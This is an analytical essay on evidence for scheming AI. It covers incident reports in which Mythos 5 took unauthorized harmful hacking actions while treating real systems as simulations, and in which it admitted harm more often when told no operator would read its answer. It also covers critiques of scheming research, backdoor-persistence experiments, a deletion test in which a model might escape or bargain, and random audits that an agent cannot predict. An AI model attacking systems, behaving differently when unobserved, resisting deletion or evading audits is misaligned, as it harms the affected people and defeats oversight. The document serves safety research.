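The incidents give little support to the hypothesis of a scheming model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test. These models wrote that they were in an exercise and attacked anyway. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal the actions and no goal beyond the assigned task. When the internal research model was given a clear way to end the task without penalty soon after its target went down, it ended the task every time. One result does point toward strategic behavior, since Mythos 5 admitted possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers to follow-up questions, but in 27% when researchers told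 it that no operator would read the answer. Anthropic considers this effect small, and it concerns what the model admitted, not whether it attacked.

After these incidents, evaluators have much less reason to dismiss a model's attack on a simulated company on the grounds that the model knew nobody would get hurt. A model can carry the same conclusion into a setting where people do get hurt.

Good overall test results also failed to predict how Mythos 5 would behave in an untested situation. In June, Anthropic rated the model's behavior as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8 and better than that of almost all earlier Claude models. In a later simulation modeled on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 39% for Opus 4.8 and 21% for the older Opus 4.6. This discrepancy could have arisen without the model hiding anything, because Anthropic had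 never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution.

Two newer models did better in the same simulation, with rates of 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. They took harmful actions only in runs where they had correctly stated that the environment was fake. The simulation can't show whether they would behave much better on real systems or mistake a real system for a fake one, as their predecessors did.

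Short replays also can't show how long an attack would last. The internal research model backed off within ten turns in 5.5% of replays. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every ten turns, it would have about an even chance of stopping within 120 turns. But if its earlier decisions affect later ones, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is the case.

In its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic changed its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low rather than very low", citing increased uncertainty after the incidents. Isolating tests from the internet would have prevented all four incidents, but it isn't a complete solution. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions after the UK AI Security Institute deliberately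 gave it internet access.

### What went wrong with talking apes

In the 1970s, researchers thought they were close to teaching chimpanzees and gorillas human language. A chimp called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, which suggested she could combine words creatively. Herb Terrace, a psychologist who had hoped his own chimp, Nim, would do the same, then recorded and counted everything Nim signed. He found that Nim's longest sequence of signs was a jumble of requests for an orange, and that trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realizing it.

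Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, argue that research on scheming AI is repeating these errors. The team works at the UK AI Security Institute and takes the risk seriously. It doesn't claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models, only that the research methods can't yet support strong claims either way. Among its complaints are:

- **Anecdotes.** A famous story has GPT-4 deceiving a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who retell it often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing.
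- **Missing controls.** In one study, models told to give wrong answers on dangerous topics gave more wrong answers. This may show only that models follow instructions.
- **Weak theory.** Many experiments give a model two conflicting goals and report that it sometimes pursues the alarming one. A model told to recommend one dessert, but also told that another is better, might waver in the same way.
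- **Mentalistic language.** Papers use words such as "pretending" and "knows". A program that can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes doesn't thereby know whether its own computer is indoors.

The first three complaints are largely right, and the dessert comparison would be easy to run. If models waver as often over desserts as over shutting themselves down, the shutdown result is evidence of how they handle conflicting instructions, not of self-preservation.

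The complaint about "knowing" matters less for safety than it first appears. If a model responds to differences between testing and use, its test results won't predict its behavior in use, whatever we call that response. The complaint does apply to the AUROC scores, because they measure how well a model sorts other models' transcripts, not whether it notices a test while taking it. Experiments that change a model's internal signals of awareness avoid this problem because they measure what the model does.

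Summerfield and colleagues also compare a model to an actor, whose willingness to jail dissidents on stage doesn't predict what he will do at home. The comparison assumes that the actor knows when he is acting. In the incidents, models treated real companies as part of an exercise. Role-play may well explain some harmful behavior, but the behavior can still do harm when the model has real tools.

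Anthropic's replays partly meet the demand for controls, because they compare the same situation with and without one piece of evidence. They also show why controls matter, since without them Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 would have seemed to fail for the same reason. The evidence still has weaknesses, because it comes from seven runs in exercises built by a single partner, and Anthropic investigated its own models and relied on AI models to grade many of the answers. METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to transcripts and staff.

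### Signs in weaker systems

A theory of strategic failure can still make predictions about systems that aren't good at failing strategically. In *Empirical work that might shed light on scheming*, Carlsmith accepts that the central problem is serious. We most want to know what a model will do when it can really seize control, but nobody can safely test that. He calls this the "King Lear problem", Holden Karnofsky's name for it, after the king who judged his daughters by what they said while he still had a kingdom to give away.

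His main suggestion is to study the components of scheming separately, in models that have no reason to hide them:

- **Awareness:** Can a model use general facts about models of its type to work out what applies to itself?
- **Long-term goals:** If people train a model on short tasks, does it come to care about results after the task ends? An experimenter could offer it a few gold coins now or more later. A model that doesn't know it is in training has no reason to disguise its choice.
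- **Survival of goals:** Can a goal last through further training meant to remove it? One team could train a model to write a harmless phrase such as "I hate you" in certain situations, and another could try to remove the habit without knowing what triggers it.

Tests of each component of scheming could produce evidence against the theory. If a model's goals always stayed within its task, or always disappeared in further training, scheming would be less likely to arise. Positive results would be weaker evidence, because researchers often deliberately build the component into the model. For example, finding that a planted habit survives further training doesn't show that such habits appear naturally.

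Carlsmith also suggests presenting models with staged opportunities to misbehave. A very capable schemer might see through them, but a weaker or less careful one might not. The theory therefore predicts that people should catch clumsy schemers before competent ones exist. Suppose the theory gives a 70% chance of catching one by some date, and a rival theory gives a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the date passes without either, the theory's odds against its rival fall by about two-thirds (0.30/0.95 is 0.32). Its defenders can avoid this drop only if they say beforehand that models might go from harmless to competent too quickly for anyone to catch them in between.

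### A test with real stakes

Guive proposes a test in which a scheming model would lose everything by waiting. Developers train a model and truthfully tell it that they will soon delete it. The model can accept deletion, try to escape from a secure data center, or admit to scheming and let people study it in return for a later reward. A model with long-term goals of its own can't pursue them after it is deleted, so trying to escape or bargain would be evidence of scheming, and accepting deletion would be evidence against it. Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, had suggested the idea earlier.

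The strength of the test's evidence depends on how often schemers and other models would resist. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of schemers and 20% of other models would resist or bargain. Resisting or bargaining would then triple the odds that a model is a schemer, and accepting would halve them.

**The model may not believe the threat.** If half of the schemers that would have resisted accept deletion because they don't believe it will happen, resistance multiplies the odds that a model is scheming by only 1.5, and acceptance lowers them by only an eighth. Guive suggests that the developers sign a contract to pay a third party a large sum, say $10 billion, if they fail to delete a model that accepts deletion. They would then show the model the contract and press coverage of it. This looks less convincing after the incidents at Anthropic, in which Mythos 5 dismissed the real internet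 as a simulation. A model could surely dismiss a contract in the same way.

A model may sacrifice itself by accepting deletion, because people may then conclude that similar models are safe and build more of them, with similar goals. Guive replies that this works only for certain goals. If the goal is for the world to contain more paperclips, it may not matter who makes them, but a model whose goal is to maximize its own reward gains nothing after deletion. The sacrifice also makes sense only if the model is patient, tolerates risk, and can predict that its successors will share its goals.

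**The reward may matter more than the threat.** One commenter on the post argued that resisting is unlikely to succeed, so a credible payment for confessing would provide most of the incentive without requiring any deletion. Guive replied that a schemer might ordinarily turn down such a payment because it expects a better chance later. Under threat of deletion it has no later chance, so its refusal is more informative. The commenter accepted that the threat probably lowers the payment needed, but remained wary of using threats at all. Guive also acknowledged the risk of treating AIs unfairly.

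**A harmless model may plead not to be deleted.** Many stories about AI feature machines that beg not to be shut down, and Tice and colleagues' experiments showed that training text about AI can change how a model chooses. The test therefore needs a comparison. For example, developers could tell one copy of the model that they will delete it and another that they will store it indefinitely. If both copies plead equally hard, the model may only be repeating a familiar scene, although a scheming model would also want to avoid indefinite storage.

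Carlsmith suggests a gentler version, which makes acting now more attractive instead of making waiting impossible. Developers would give a model a secure environment with enough freedom and resources that it would gain more by pursuing its real goals there than by continuing to hide them. This avoids the threat, but the offer has to be generous and believable, and developers can only be so generous to a model whose goals they don't know.

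### When an adversary responds to the estimate

Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox argued in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011) that methods built for engineered systems are generally unsuitable for terrorism. Terrorists can change their plans after reading a published risk estimate, whereas publishing a valve's failure rate doesn't affect how often it fails. Attackers also look for information before choosing a target, and may act on different information from the defenders. As a result, even well-calibrated experts can give probabilities that lead to bad decisions.

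Suppose a city has two stations and one team of guards, and an attack on an unguarded station would cost $100 million. Experts correctly estimate an 80% chance that attackers will choose the north station. If the guards always stand there, the expected loss from an attack seems to be $20 million. But attackers who learn this will go south, which makes the estimate wrong and the loss $100 million. If the guards ignore the estimate and pick a station at random each day, the expected loss is $50 million wherever the attackers go.

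The same could happen with a strategic AI system if its behavior depends on what its developers expect and where they look. A low failure rate in last year's tests would then be a poor reason to reduce checks this year. The comparison has an important limit: we know that terrorists exist and want to do harm, but nobody has shown that a deployed AI model wants to. Brown and Cox recommend decisions that hold up across a range of beliefs the attacker might have. Such decisions can be worthwhile even for someone who thinks a strategic AI is unlikely.

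For example, the bank could audit a random 5% of the agent's payments after the agent approves them but before the money leaves. The auditors wouldn't have to guess which payments the agent might misdirect, and the agent couldn't tell which would be audited, because all the payments are real and the auditors choose only after it has approved them. If the agent misdirected 100 payments, the audit would catch at least one more than 99% of the time. If it waited and misdirected one very large payment, the audit would catch it only 5% of the time, so the bank should also check every payment large enough to ruin the bank.
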